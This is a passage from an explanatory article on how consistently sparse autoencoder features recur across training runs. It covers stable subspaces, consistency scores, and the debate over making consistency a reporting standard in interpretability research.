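The features also change with the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, the share of matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Two SAEs can therefore score similarly on overall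 measures even when most of their features differ.

### Stable subspaces with unstable features

When a feature fails to recur, a combination of other features may still carry the same information. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any in the second, so by the 0.7 rule no feature recurs. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any activation in that space can be written as a weighted sum of either set.

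Gerasimov and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2. The features that almost never recurred occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupied in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in another. The team then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but the team notes that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

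The result supports using a group of features together to detect a concept when a single feature is unstable. A probe trained on the whole subspace could in principle carry over to a new SAE, unlike a threshold on one feature.

Unstable features also seem to affect the model's predictions less. Removing them hurt predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features, which fire more often. But a small average effect isn't a reason to ignore a feature, because an auditor may be looking for something rare. The descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

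### Should consistency be a standard?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how consistently features recur across training runs. If features change from run to run, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and researchers have to describe and test the features again after each run. People who edit a feature to steer a model or remove knowledge also assume that the feature isn't just an accident of one run.

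Song and colleagues propose a score that pairs the features of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. Their best SAEs for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. However, they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and the average can be high even when many pairs match poorly. For example, it is 0.80 if three quarters of the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35. Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency separately for features that fire at different rates, because the rarest features in their SAE had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most frequent had 0.96.

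Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from this inconsistency that an SAE's dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than the list of features the model really uses. On this view, there is no single correct dictionary for different runs to converge on. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety.

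Consistency is also an imperfect guide to correctness. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, an SAE had 160 entries for 80 true features. Its features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs learned different features from among several good candidates. Conversely, because SAE training rewards absorption, a "starts with S" feature could miss "short" in every run and still look perfectly consistent.

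Recent papers also measure recurrence in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports average feature similarity, the share of features with similarity above 0.7, and a stricter share that requires the encoder and decoder to agree. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting the share of matched pairs that pass a test of their effect on the output, since two features can point in similar directions but affect the output differently.

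A standard is easiest to justify when the claim is about the model, such as that it has a distinct internal feature for deception. A feature found in only one of nine SAEs is weak evidence for that claim. Someone who keeps one SAE fixed and uses one of its features as a detector doesn't need the feature to recur in other SAEs, as long as it passes a test on fresh inputs. But if they retrain the SAE, they have to measure the detector's error rates again, even if the new SAE contains a closely matching feature.
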